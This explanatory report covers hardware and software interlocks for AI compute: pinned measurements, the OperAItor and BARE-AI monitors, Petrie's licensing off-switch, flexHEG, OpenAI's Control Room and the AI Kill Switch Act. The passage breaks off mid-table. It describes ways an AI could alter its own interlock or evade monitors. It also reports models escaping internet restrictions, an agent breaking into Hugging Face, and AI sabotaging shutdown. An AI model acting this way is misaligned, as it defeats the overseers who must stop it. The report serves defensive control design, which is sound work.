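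Access to the logic's clock is harmless while new readings keep arriving, but dangerous if the adversary can also block them. Blocking readings normally causes a denial once the last good reading reaches the maximum age of 0.5 seconds. If the clock runs at a tenth of its proper speed, that reading remains acceptable for 5 seconds, and if the clock is stopped, it remains acceptable indefinitely. A designer therefore has to consider what an adversary could do with several kinds of access at once.

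Write access can also be indirect. For example, the rack's software may have no connection to the interlock but still be able to change a file on a management server. If a maintenance program later copies the power limit from that file to the interlock, the rack's software can change the limit.

1. List everything that the rack's software can write to.
2. Add everything that the items on the list can write to.
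3. Repeat step 2 until the list stops growing.

The rack may be able to influence its own interlock if the final list includes the permit, the reading, the settings, the clock or the reset. The list should also include people, because an agent that can send messages to a technician may be able to get a limit changed by asking.

### Pinned measurement

A pinned measurement is one whose sensor, scale, limit and clock are fixed so that no message from the guarded system can change or replace them. Only the reading varies. The term isn't established, but the idea draws on two established practices.

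Industrial plants often give a safety system its own sensors, separate from those of the ordinary controls, so that one broken sensor can't mislead both. But a separate sensor isn't necessarily pinned. If the rack had a second power meter, and the rack's software could change that meter's scale over the network, the meter would protect against a fault in the first one but not against the software.

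In remote attestation, a verifier compares a device's evidence with fixed reference values, such as the expected fingerprint of the device's software. These values come from a separate party, typically the manufacturer, because a device that supplied its own would always match them. The rack's 100 kW limit has the same role as a reference value, so it too has to come from outside the rack. Attestation evidence usually comes from the device itself, but a pinned reading comes from a sensor that the guarded system can't write to.

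Whether a measurement is pinned depends on the adversary. A meter may have an internal screw that an electrician can easily reach but no program on the rack can.

### Pinning the rack's interlock

To prevent the rack from changing its own power measurement, a designer has to address each kind of write access. The reset and the permit need the same protection, because even a perfect measurement is useless if the rack can close its own contactor.

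The interlock's logic runs on its own small controller, and only that controller can send current to the contactor's coil. The rack can have a contact in series with the coil so that its software can cut the power in an emergency. Because the contact is in series, the software can't use it to turn the power on unless the controller is also sending current.

The meter measures power on the supply cable outside the rack, and a dedicated cable carries its signal to the logic. The rack's own chips may also report how much power they use. The logic can safely use this figure as an additional condition, issuing a permit only if both figures are between 0 and 100 kW. It must not average them, because if the meter shows 130 kW and the rack reports 10 kW, the average is 70 kW and the contactor stays closed.

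The settings are fixed in hardware. A resistor or a small mechanical switch in a locked box sets the limit, and the meter's construction fixes its scale. The logic has a single meter input, so no command can select a different meter, and the wiring determines which signal means "permit". Ideally, the controller has no function for changing settings over a network, because someone might be able to re-enable a disabled one.

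The controller measures the age of each reading with its own oscillator and takes no time signal from the network. It needs only elapsed time, so its clock never has to be set to the correct date. A watchdog with a separate oscillator opens the contactor if the controller's clock stops.

A person resets the interlock with a button beside the rack. Like the arming command for CERN's permit loops, the button works only once per press, even if it jams. If maintenance staff need a bypass, they can use a mechanical key, with a timer that ends the bypass if they forget to.

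### Ways to close a write path

Leaving out the connection gives the strongest protection and is the easiest option to inspect. Its main disadvantage is that someone has to walk to the rack to read the meter or change a limit, which may be impractical in a building with thousands of racks.

A one-way link, or data diode, solves part of this problem. It may be an optical fibre with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. If the transmitter is on the interlock's side, staff elsewhere can watch the readings, but nobody can send commands back through the fibre. A link in the other direction would be much less useful, because it would keep information from leaking out of the interlock but would still let false limits in.

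The link also has to be physically one-way. A firewall rule can make an ordinary network connection one-way, but anyone who can change the rule can reverse the direction. Software can't reverse a link whose receiver has no transmitting circuitry. But acknowledgements and nonces don't work over a single one-way link because they need messages in both directions, so a remote display has to detect old readings by their timestamps or counters instead.

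RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes using data diodes for entire data centres to protect trained AI models from the most advanced state adversaries. RAND says that such centres can be built today with proven technology, but that their limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for many uses. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The diodes would protect models and data, so the proposal is stronger evidence that one-way links are practical in AI data centres than that they are useful for interlocks.

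A manufacturer can fix settings in a chip by burning fuses, tiny links that nobody can restore afterward. This protects a scale or limit even if software has full control of the network, but it doesn't prevent forged readings.

If the meter and the logic have to communicate over a network that an adversary may control, it is useful for the meter to sign each reading together with a nonce. This helps only if the rack's software can't use the meter's key. Some AI chip designs build the keys into the hardware to keep software from using them.

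| Means | What it protects | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| No connection | Everything the rack could reach over a network | The physical equipment and the quantity being measured |
| One-way link outwards | The same, while staff can still see the readings | The readings on their way to the staff |
| Settings fixed in hardware | The scale, limit and meaning of the signal | The readings, the clock and the contactor |
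| Signed readings with a nonce | Readings on their way to the logic | The key, the sensor and the settings |

When the rack and its interlock are in the same room, a short dedicated cable may make signatures unnecessary. Over longer distances, a designer would probably combine signed readings with settings fixed in hardware, because each protects something the other doesn't.

### AI operators that can't change their interlocks

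*OperAItor* applies this separation to its simulated chemical plant. The AI agents can adjust the targets of eight control loops within fixed ranges, change the feed rate, start standby pumps and request a few auxiliary operations. They have no command that bypasses an interlock or changes its threshold. The plant applies the interlocks' overrides after processing the agents' requests.

One of the simulated faults shows the value of separate readings. The pressure sensor for the ordinary controls reads 1.2 bar too low, so when the controller brings the reading to its normal 3.0 bar, the true pressure is 4.2 bar. The plant's interlock uses the true pressure, and at 4.0 bar it stops the heating and opens the vents. An interlock that shared the faulty sensor would receive a reading of 3.0 bar and wouldn't act until the true pressure reached 5.2 bar.

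The agents can ask to reset some of the interlocks, but only after the process has returned to a safe range, which for this interlock means below 3.8 bar. They can't ask to reset the six interlocks that stop the whole plant. This rule wouldn't be safe on the rack, because opening the contactor is enough to meet the condition for a reset.

The agents still made poor decisions even though they couldn't change the interlocks. In one series of tests, the language model GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes while a fault lasted. The plant stopped in nine of the 20 scenarios when the system carried out every well-formed request, compared with 18 when there were no agents. When a second call to the same model reviewed each request, the plant stopped in 11 scenarios. Fixed rules about evidence, authority and operating procedures reduced this to five. Each combination ran only once per scenario,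 so the difference between nine and 11 may be chance, but the tests gave no sign that review by the same model made the plant safer.

The fixed rules also treated an agent's own diagnosis as a hypothesis. A request had to cite measurements, alarms or other facts from a log that the platform compiled itself. This applied pinning to evidence, so an agent couldn't justify an action by writing a convincing description of the plant.

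The experiments assumed that the interlocks' measurements were pinned but didn't test how well pinning works. No scenario included a fault in a protective sensor. The agents' task was to keep the plant running, not to defeat its protection. Simulated time stopped while the agents decided, so the tests couldn't show the effects of stale approvals.

### A monitor on the same chip

Separation is harder inside a chip, where the monitor and the guarded system share the same silicon. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor for AI chips that detects flipped bits in a neural network's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. A few flips can ruin a network. In an earlier attack cited in the paper, flipping 13 of 93 million bits reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%.

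As the network runs, the monitor collects statistics from each layer, such as the share of values close to zero. A small detector compares them with a profile of the undamaged network. It can raise an alert, or act as an interlock by halting the affected part of the chip.

Rahaman and colleagues argue that an adversary who can flip bits in the weights can't do the same to the monitor, because the monitor is much smaller. The weights take up tens to hundreds of megabytes, so they have to be stored in separate memory chips, where heavy use of one row of memory can disturb the rows beside it. The monitor needs only a few kilobytes, which fit in on-chip memory that doesn't have this weakness and that ordinary software can't address.

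The monitor is also small enough to protect with little extra hardware. Three copies of the detector with a majority vote would add about 0.086 square millimetres, less than 4% of the area of the smallest AI chip that Rahaman and colleagues considered. The chip can also compare the detector's stored parameters with a fingerprint in fuses or other permanent memory. If they don't match, it raises an alert and quarantines the network's output.

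Trusted firmware, the low-level software that the chip checks at startup, can configure the monitor's counters and thresholds, but ordinary programs can't. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that if an adversary compromises the firmware, the monitor is only as secure as the rest of the platform. The measurement is therefore protected only from software that can't alter the firmware. An AI agent that administers its own servers and installs their updates might be able to alter it.

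They also exclude hidden circuits added during design or manufacture, and physical probing of the chip. Within those limits the argument for isolation is plausible, but it rests on the hardware's design, not on attempts to attack a finished monitor. The tests measured how well the statistics reveal damaged weights. Detection accuracy reached 98% on vision models and ranged from 74% to 95% on language models. These figures come from software that imitated the counters on a graphics processor, and from a larger detector than the compact one meant for the chip.

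### Objections to pinning

A pinned sensor can still give a misleading reading if the guarded system can influence what it measures. Suppose the rack's interlock used a temperature sensor beside a fan that the rack controls. The rack could speed up the fan and cool the sensor while its chips overheated. A signature wouldn't help, because the reading would be accurate for the air around the sensor.

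Rahaman and colleagues tested a similar problem on their monitor. They simulated an adversary that knew which statistics the monitor used and chose both the bit flips and the network's inputs to keep those statistics looking normal. Detection accuracy was still at least 93.8%. That is good for a detector, but an interlock that gets up to 6.2% of cases wrong isn't enough by itself against an adversary who can try repeatedly.

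One reply is to measure at a point the guarded system can't avoid, such as the only cable that supplies the rack. Another is to compare two related quantities, like the level and the flow at Buncefield. Almost all the electricity the rack uses becomes heat, so if cooling water carries that heat away,

power in kW ≈ 4.2 × water flow in kg/s × temperature rise in °C

At a flow of 3 kilograms per second, the water warms by about 6.3 °C at 80 kW and 10.3 °C at 130 kW. If the meter shows 80 kW while the water warms by 10 °C, at least one instrument is wrong, and the interlock should deny permission. To hide the overload, an adversary would have to make the power meter and the water sensors give false readings that agree. The comparison can expose a lasting deception but may miss a short one, because the water takes time to warm up. The water sensors need pinning as well.

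A more basic objection is that the interlock may measure the wrong thing. Power draw helps predict whether the rack will overheat, but it is a poor guide to what the rack is computing, since a harmful program and a useful one can both run at 80 kW. The limit also controls only the rate of computation. A job that needs 24,000 kilowatt-hours would take five days at 200 kW and ten at 100 kW, so the limit delays the job without preventing it. More efficient software could also do more work with the same power.

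Pinning makes this worse in one respect, because a fixed limit gives the system a clear target to work around. The designer can add a meter for total energy, or a separate interlock on the network link if the concern is stolen data. Each addition covers one more specific harm. The claim that the rack draws no more than 100 kW is still true and useful, but it doesn't mean the rack is safe.

A limit that software can't change is hard to correct when it is wrong. If a manufacturer burned a limit of 1,000 kW into a fuse instead of 100 kW, the interlock would be useless even though software couldn't change the limit. A correct limit may also need to change later, for example after an upgrade to the cooling system.

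A designer can make the limit easy to tighten and hard to loosen. The logic could accept a second limit over the network and always use the lower one:

limit in force = min(fixed limit, network limit)

Staff could then correct the 1,000 kW mistake remotely by sending a limit of 100 kW. Nobody could use the network to raise the limit above the fixed value, although an adversary could lower it and force a shutdown. For a minimum, such as the required flow of cooling water, the logic would use the higher of the two values rather than the lower.

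This arrangement has a weakness when the fixed limit is wrong. If the logic lost the network limit in a restart and fell back on the fuse, the limit would jump from 100 back to 1,000 kW. The logic must therefore treat a missing network limit as a denial, as it does a missing reading. It must also reject any message that would raise the network limit, because a forged one could undo the correction. Raising the limit should require a visit to the rack, and the technician should check the reason with someone other than the AI system that would get the extra power.

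## How do designs for AI chips and data centres apply these rules?

An owner can bypass the rack's contactor by connecting the chips to a different power supply. Governments face this risk when smugglers obtain AI chips, or when one country has to trust another's promise to limit its computing. Some designers therefore put the interlock inside the chip or in a sealed case around it. An AI company that wants to stop its own models already controls the building, so it can put the interlock in software.

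### A licence that runs out with use

In the embedded off-switch that Petrie proposed in September 2025, each of the thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, renews its own permission in five steps:

1. The block generates a random 128-bit nonce.
2. The chip's owner sends the nonce to an authorizer, such as a national regulator.
3. The authorizer uses a private key to sign a licence that is valid only for that nonce.
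4. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer built into the circuit.
5. If the signature is correct, the block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.

Each nonce works once, so the owner can't reuse an old licence. The messages can travel over any network, because an adversary who alters them can cause a denial but can't create a permit. The block contains no secret, so someone who reads every transistor learns only the public key, which can check licences but not sign them. Software can't replace that key because it is part of the wiring.

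Because each operation uses up one unit of the allowance and the block halts its part of the chip at zero, the maximum age of a licence is an amount of use, not a length of time. For example, a block might control an adder that works a billion times a second. A licence for 12 hours at that speed would add

10⁹ × 12 × 3,600 = 4.32 × 10¹³ operations

to the allowance. If the adder worked at a tenth of that speed, the licence would last five days, but the chip could do no more additions.

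Counting operations also removes the danger of a stopped clock, because stopping the chip's clock would stop the computation as well.

However, the authorizer can't know when a licence will run out. A chip could stay switched on but idle for a month, then use its allowance after the reasons for granting it had changed. Petrie's rules also set no upper limit on the allowance, so an authorizer that wants to stop owners from building up a reserve has to limit how many licences it issues.

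The authorizer also cannot withdraw a licence after issuing it, because the design has no "off" signal. If a danger is discovered one hour into a 12-hour licence, the chip can keep running for the other 11. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which gives owners time to restore a broken connection but also lets a chip run for days after the authorizer has decided to stop it. That delay may be acceptable for a training run that takes months, but it is too long to stop an AI agent that can do its damage in an afternoon.

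The block checks authorization and measures only its own use, so it does not stop a licensed chip from running a harmful program. Petrie mentions licences for particular models or workloads as a possible extension.

### Why thousands of blocks?

Most of a block's circuitry checks signatures. Petrie cites a published circuit that does this with fewer than 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up

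10,000 × 40,000/80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

of the chip.

If an attack worked on each block with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, the chance that it would work on all of 1,000 blocks would be

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵

But identical blocks can share a flaw that lets one method defeat them all. Petrie therefore proposes putting several kinds of block on each chip, with different signature algorithms. One kind uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must supply 50 of them. Petrie estimates that after five years of monthly licences, an adversary who had seen every one would still need about a year to forge a new one, at one guess a second.

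The number of blocks an adversary has to defeat also depends on the program. A program that could run using only parts of the chip that no block controls would need no licence. Petrie proposes auditing the chip's layout to confirm that every path for data or computation passes through several blocks.

The defence against reused licences depends on nonces not repeating. In a footnote, Petrie estimates how many licences a million chips would use in five years, with 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences per block per day:

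10³ × 10⁶ × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10¹²

The footnote's result, 36 × 10¹², is ten times too high, though it would be right for 10,000 blocks per chip. With the corrected figure, the chance that a new nonce matches an earlier one is about 10⁻²⁶ instead of the stated 10⁻²⁵. The conclusion holds either way. Even if all billion blocks produced a new nonce every second for five years, the chance of a single match with those licences would be about 2 in a billion.

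These odds hold only if the random number generator works. An adversary who could make it repeat its output could reuse old licences, so Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness. Another version of the block builds its nonce from a serial number and a counter, and advances the counter by permanently changing a bit of memory. Five years of daily licences would need about 2,000 such bits. Changing a bit takes a high voltage from outside the block, which an adversary might be able to cut off. To fail closed, the block would have to confirm that the counter had advanced before accepting a licence.

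### Licensing in firmware

Petrie had earlier proposed putting a similar check in firmware, because existing chips could receive it as an update. AI chips generally have small processors that manage the rest of the chip. Modified firmware on these processors could stop the chip from working unless a manufacturer or regulator renewed its authorization.

Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the security of this arrangement depends on two features many devices already have. Secure Boot lets a device run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Rollback protection rejects firmware with a version number lower than the one stored in secure memory. Without rollback protection, an owner could reinstall outdated firmware from before the licensing rule, and Secure Boot would accept it because its signature is still valid.

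Firmware licensing has fewer separate defences than the embedded design. If someone physically disturbs a chip while Secure Boot is checking a signature, the check may wrongly pass, and altered firmware can then ignore the licensing rule everywhere on the chip. Manufacturers can repeat the check to make this harder. Petrie presents firmware licensing as the fastest option to deploy and embedded blocks as more secure.

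A regulator could also refuse to renew a licence until an auditor has accepted evidence, from remote attestation, of how the owner used the previous licence. Attestation alone doesn't stop the owner from running other work without recording it, but needing a new licence gives the owner a reason to keep a record. Because the evidence covers only the previous licence period, a violation can continue until the current licence expires.

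### An interlock on the data path

Petrie and Aarne's report, commissioned by the British research funding agency ARIA, describes flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. In this design, a small computer called the Guarantee Processor would monitor an AI accelerator (the AI chip with its memory and circuit board) and check whether its work follows agreed rules. A Secure Enclosure would protect both the processor and the accelerator from tampering.

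In the version that Petrie and Aarne consider more robust, all data and instructions enter the accelerator through a component they call the Interlock, so the Guarantee Processor can block work that breaks a rule. If the Interlock stopped passing data, the accelerator would get no new work, just as an open contact stops the current in an energized loop. A monitor plugged in beside the data path can report a violation, but it can't block the data, and an adversary can fake its readings more easily.

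The Guarantee Processor could draw on several measurements:

- Memory contents can confirm claims about the structure of an AI model, and an auditor can later compare them with the developer's records.
- Instructions show what the accelerator has been told to do, but only a trustworthy accelerator will actually do it.
- Network traffic shows how accelerators divide a large job. A single accelerator may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication whatever the job is.
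- Performance counters record the number of calculations and the use of memory.
- Power use can help to identify the type of work, and an adversary can't easily falsify it without changing the hardware.

These measurements are pinned only if the sensor and its connection are inside the enclosure and the accelerator's software can't change them. Petrie and Aarne also recommend checking several independent sources against each other.

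The Interlock may also have to encrypt data that leaves the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne assume about 75 operations per byte and compare the total with an H100's capacity of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second. The cost depends on which path the Interlock guards:

| Data path | Data per second | Share of computing power needed for encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | 3,000 GB | 11% |
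| Direct links between accelerators | 900 GB | 3% |
| Connection to the wider network | 128 GB | 0.5% |

The network connection is the cheapest place to put a guard, and a guard there is the easiest to add to existing machines because a manufacturer could replace or reprogram the network card. However, a job small enough to run inside one server might send little or nothing through that card, so the card would have to read the accelerator's memory directly to check it.

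Encryption can also control which accelerators work together. Before a large job starts, each Guarantee Processor sends its encryption key only to the accelerators approved to take part. In one version, an outside authority gives this approval and can limit how long it lasts. Any other accelerator may receive the data but can't read it. A lost key or an unanswered request therefore prevents the accelerators from working together, although each can still work alone.

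### The clock and the rules

Some guarantees depend on time, such as a monthly limit on computation, so Petrie and Aarne require a reliable real-time clock. Relying on a clock makes flexHEG vulnerable in a way that Petrie's operation counters are not. Anyone who could set the clock forward by a month would get the next month's allowance early, so the clock needs as much protection as the limit.

The rules must be easy to change, because nobody can predict which AI workloads will be dangerous in five years. Under flexHEG, a change takes effect only if enough parties from a list fixed in advance approve it. Which parties must approve can depend on the change. In an agreement between two countries, a new limit might need both countries' signatures, while a software fix might need only one.

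Updates may also change the rules for approving later updates. This is risky because a group that gathered enough signatures once could permanently lower the number required. A cautious designer would require more signatures for such a change than for any other. The Guarantee Processor would also need rollback protection, or an owner could restore an old limit by resubmitting the update that introduced it.

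### What happens when someone opens the case

A flexHEG enclosure can be tamper-evident or tamper-responsive. A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors that someone has opened it, which is enough if they visit regularly and can wait until the next visit to find out. A tamper-responsive enclosure disables the accelerator before the intruder can reach the Guarantee Processor. A country needs a tamper-responsive enclosure if it wants assurance about how another country will use its chips in the future, because that country might one day break the agreement openly.

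The enclosure could detect an opening by measuring the electrical properties of a fine conductor embedded in its walls, since cutting the conductor changes them. Other sensors could detect radiation, lasers or sudden changes in temperature. To disable the accelerator, Petrie and Aarne suggest discharging capacitors through the chip, igniting a thin layer of reactive material on its surface, or permanently changing bits throughout its circuits.

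The enclosure's sensors need a battery so that they still work when someone unplugs the machine. If the battery ran down, the sensors would stop working and the enclosure would be vulnerable. To fail closed, the enclosure would have to disable the accelerator before the battery ran out. Another design derives a secret key from the physical properties of the enclosure. Breaking the enclosure changes those properties and destroys the key, even without a battery. But reading the key can take seconds, while an active sensor can respond in about a millisecond. Also, an adversary who already has a copy of whatever the key protects may not need the key.

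Permanent disablement cannot be reversed, so each false alarm loses the owner a working accelerator. If each of 100,000 accelerators triggered by mistake only once in 1,000 years, the owner would still lose about 100 a year. Petrie and Aarne describe a less drastic way to protect secrets, in which the enclosure erases its data and keys. Each accelerator also sends a frequent "all OK" signal, and staff investigate if the signal stops.

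Cooling and repairs limit the choice of enclosure. An AI chip can give off as much as 1,200 watts of heat, which has to pass through the wall. A larger case around a whole rack avoids some of the difficulty, but it then contains more parts that may need repair. With 72 accelerators and a 5% chance that each fails within a year, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.95⁷² ≈ 97.5%

Opening the case for each repair would defeat its purpose, so Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators.

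### OpenAI's 35-second halt

A company that physically controls its computers can stop its own models without a sealed case. On 9 November 2026, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Control Room*, model output also stops if the system goes down.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a system that controls inference, the process by which a trained model produces output. Control Room gives each job an identification number when the job starts. The job sends this number with every request for model output, and the program running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop a job, a monitoring system sends Control Room a termination request, and the job's later requests for output are denied.

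Control Room thus combines a stop order with a continuing permit. If the program that runs the models loses contact with Control Room, it gives no output to any job. According to The Insider's Russian-language news report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this rule already applied to research on OpenAI's most advanced models when the system launched, and the company planned to extend it to other research within days.

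Stopping a particular job still requires an explicit order. If the monitor failed or its termination request got lost, Control Room would keep authorizing the job. A stricter design would require the monitor to renew each job's permit every few seconds, so that Control Room would also stop authorizing the job if the renewals stopped. The drawback is that a faulty monitor could then stop a good experiment.

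The 35-second delay comes from a cache, which stores recent permissions so that Control Room can handle the volume of requests. In the terms used for the rack, a cached permission is a held value, and 35 seconds is effectively its maximum age. A model that writes 100 words a second could produce 3,500 more words in that time, and 1,000 copies could produce 3.5 million. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

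An incident in September 2026 suggests that the main delay may come before the last 35 seconds of a shutdown. A model in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and staff ended the job by hand two and a half hours later. The job should have stopped automatically but didn't. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

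Control Room shortens the final step, from the order to the halt. Sakharov's total delay also includes the time needed for detection and decision. In September, detection alone took up to 15 minutes, about 26 times as long as the new system's longest delay.

OpenAI put the check in the inference software because researchers constantly change their experiment code. An experiment whose code is faulty or doesn't respond to a stop request still can't get output without a permit. The protection fails if someone runs a model on software that doesn't check with Control Room, so OpenAI continually searches for models running outside the system.

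Control Room also stops only new model output, so an ordinary program that an agent had already started on another machine could keep running. The network therefore needs its own protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training clusters with no live internet access, where the company's strongest models repeatedly try to break out as a test. All of these barriers are software or network equipment that OpenAI controls. They could restrain a model that has no write access to them, but they give other companies and governments no assurance about OpenAI itself.

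### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would give the government a say in such decisions. It would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model's output, cut off users and shut the model down. It would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

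The Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to act after a serious incident, such as one involving at least ten deaths, $100 million in damage, or an AI system interfering with an instruction to shut it down. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that the government would have no switch of its own. The company would have to carry out the order "as soon as practicable", and defying it could cost up to $20 million a day. An appeal would not suspend the order.

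For this stop command to work, somebody has to notice the incident, the Secretary has to consult other officials and issue the order, and the company has to carry it out. The bill does not require a system to stop if the company loses contact with it. That omission matters most when an AI system has sabotaged its own shutdown mechanism, which is one of the cases the bill names. The company could then carry out the order only if it had another way to stop the system, such as cutting the power. The Department of Homeland Security would write detailed rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and it could use them to require a continuing permit.

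Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill might not have covered that break-in. The bill excludes incidents in structured tests, and the break-in began in one. The bill also covers only systems that companies offer to others, and the break-in involved an unreleased model. On 26 November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the current term ends in January.

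### What exists so far

Control Room is the only one of these systems in regular use. Petrie's embedded off-switch is a design with cost estimates, and the paper reports no test on a chip. By April 2025, the flexHEG work had produced a prototype that measures power.

Many of the parts are on sale, though. Petrie and Aarne mention Intel processors with a separate security unit that can license features, and H100 chips that can encrypt some of their traffic. IBM and Private Machines sell tamper-responsive enclosures with the highest rating under a US government standard. But those enclosures protect small security devices, and a designer would have to adapt them to hardware that gives off far more heat.

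| Design | What a permit depends on | What happens if contact is lost | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded off-switch | A signed licence | The chip stops when its allowance runs out | Design on paper, September 2025 |
| Firmware licensing | A signed licence | The chip stops when its authorization runs out | Proposal that would use existing security features |
| flexHEG | Rules about the measured work | The local processor keeps applying its rules | Prototype that measures power, April 2025 |
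| Control Room | A job number that nobody has cancelled | All requests get a denial | In use, November 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No permit required | The bill has no rule for this | In committee, November 2026 |

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding flexHEG to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in the most advanced AI work. If manufacturers had started in December 2026, the change would be complete between the middle of 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, and only additions to existing machines could realistically come close to that date.

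### Is a built-in off-switch a vulnerability?

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposes building kill switches or backdoors into chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that Nvidia's chips do not have them and should not. He argued that any such feature would help hackers and hostile governments. He cited the Clipper chip, a US encryption chip of the 1990s with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws.

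Petrie's security goals rule out using the blocks to halt legitimate work, steal data or alter results. Independent experts would audit the final design, then take apart a sample of finished chips to look for unauthorized changes. The manufacturer would not have to keep the mechanism secret, which distinguishes it from a backdoor.

The comparison with a backdoor is also misleading because a thief who stole the authorizer's private key couldn't use it to switch off anyone's chips. The thief could sign licences and give chips unlimited permits, but the blocks accept no "off" signal. Stopping the chips would require blocking the licences or destroying every copy of the key. Petrie recommends keeping backups of the key in several places in case some are destroyed, and using separate keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a theft. The first precaution partly works against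 the second, since every backup is another copy that could be stolen.

Other parts of Nvidia's objection are harder to answer. The blocks could fail by accident, and the more blocks a chip has, the more likely this is. If one failed block is enough to spoil a computation, and each of 10,000 blocks has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, about 1% of chips will fail. Petrie expects ordinary methods of chip testing to control this risk. The nonces could also give a compromised chip a way to send secrets out of the data centre. A set of nonces is only about 10 kilobytes, but random numbers look just like encrypted data, so a guard at the exit couldn't easily tell them apart. For flexHEG, an adversary who could trigger the tamper response could permanently destroy expensive hardware rather than just interrupt its work.

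The authorizer can also stop every chip legally by refusing to sign. Petrie proposes dividing the signing power among several independent parties. If a licence needs k of n possible signatures, any k parties can together issue an unauthorized licence, and any n − k + 1 can block a legitimate one. When three of five must sign, three parties are enough to do either. When all five must sign, issuing an unauthorized licence takes all five, but any one of them can shut down the chips.

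Cryptography can enforce whichever numbers the parties choose, but it can't determine who the parties should be. A buyer whose government is among the five may find the arrangement safer than a chip under one country's control. If the buyer's country has no vote, the chip still depends on foreign governments continuing to approve its use, however well the circuit works.

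## What does denial by default cost, and when is stopping the greater danger?

An interlock that denies permission whenever information is missing will sometimes stop a machine that was running safely. The cost inequality in the first section counts the loss from one such stop, but not how people respond to repeated needless stops. It also assumes that a stopped machine is safe.

### False denials and bypasses

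People bypass interlocks that get in their way. In a 2006 study, HVBG, then the federation of German accident insurers, estimated that workers had bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or some of the time. The usual motives include working faster and getting a better view of the tool.

Bypasses can make a strict interlock less safe than a lenient one. Suppose a strict interlock on the AI rack misses only 0.1% of overloads, but its false denials annoy the staff so much that they bypass it 5% of the time. The share of overloads that get through is

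0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 5.1%

A lenient interlock that misses 1% of overloads but that nobody bypasses is about five times better. The real gap may be wider, because staff are most likely to use a bypass during faults and repairs, when overloads are also more likely. An adversary who can tell when the bypass is on will wait until then to act.

Needless stops also lead people to ignore useful ones. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, notes that investigators discovered the Triton malware only because it accidentally shut down a petrochemical plant. Staff used to clearing false shutdowns might have restarted the plant without investigating the cause.

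Chip designers have the same problem with sensors that detect signs of tampering, such as abnormal voltage or laser light. A sensor that is too sensitive keeps resetting the chip in normal use, so manufacturers have traditionally included a fuse that disables it. OpenTitan's guidelines warn that an adversary could use the fuse too, and suggest deriving the chip's secret keys partly from the state of any bypass. A chip with a disabled sensor then produces different keys, so it can still run for repairs but can't read data protected with the normal keys. Similarly, the rack could disconnect its external network link whenever someone turns the bypass key. The bypass would still be useful for maintenance, but much less useful for ordinary work or for stealing data.

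It is better to prevent false denials, many of which come from conditions that cover more than the action depends on. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) describes XAIR, software that checks commands from AI planners and other sources just before they reach a factory controller. Each command states how long it stays valid and what it assumes, for example that the production line is running. XAIR can also compare version numbers, which go up when the factory's recorded state changes, to detect any change since it approved the command.

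If the version goes up with every update from every sensor, ordinary traffic invalidates good commands. With λ random updates a second and Δ seconds between approval and the last check, the share of valid commands denied is

1 − e^(−λΔ)

At 100 updates a second and a gap of 10 milliseconds, the expected rate of false denials is 63%. On an emulated factory network, D'Agati and colleagues measured rates of 12% at 20 updates a second and 64% at 100. A version that covered only the values a command depended on caused no false denials in the same test.

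Even the narrower version did badly with a reading that changed constantly. In a replayed recording from a hydraulic test rig, it blocked up to 37% of valid commands, although the pressure never crossed its threshold. Counting only the condition's changes between true and false removed these false denials too, and still caught a condition that had failed and recovered. But this method needs more computing. With 10,000 conditions to track, the faster of two storage layouts applied only about 11 updates a second, so XAIR's record could fall behind the factory's actual state.

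### Forced shutdowns

Anyone who can cut a signal that the interlock needs can stop the machine. Extra meters may make this easier or harder, depending on how the logic combines them. Suppose the rack has three power meters, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong in either direction.

| Permits needed | Chance of a false permit | Chance of a false denial | Meters an adversary must control for a false permit | Meters an adversary must control to force a shutdown |
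|---|---|---|---|---|
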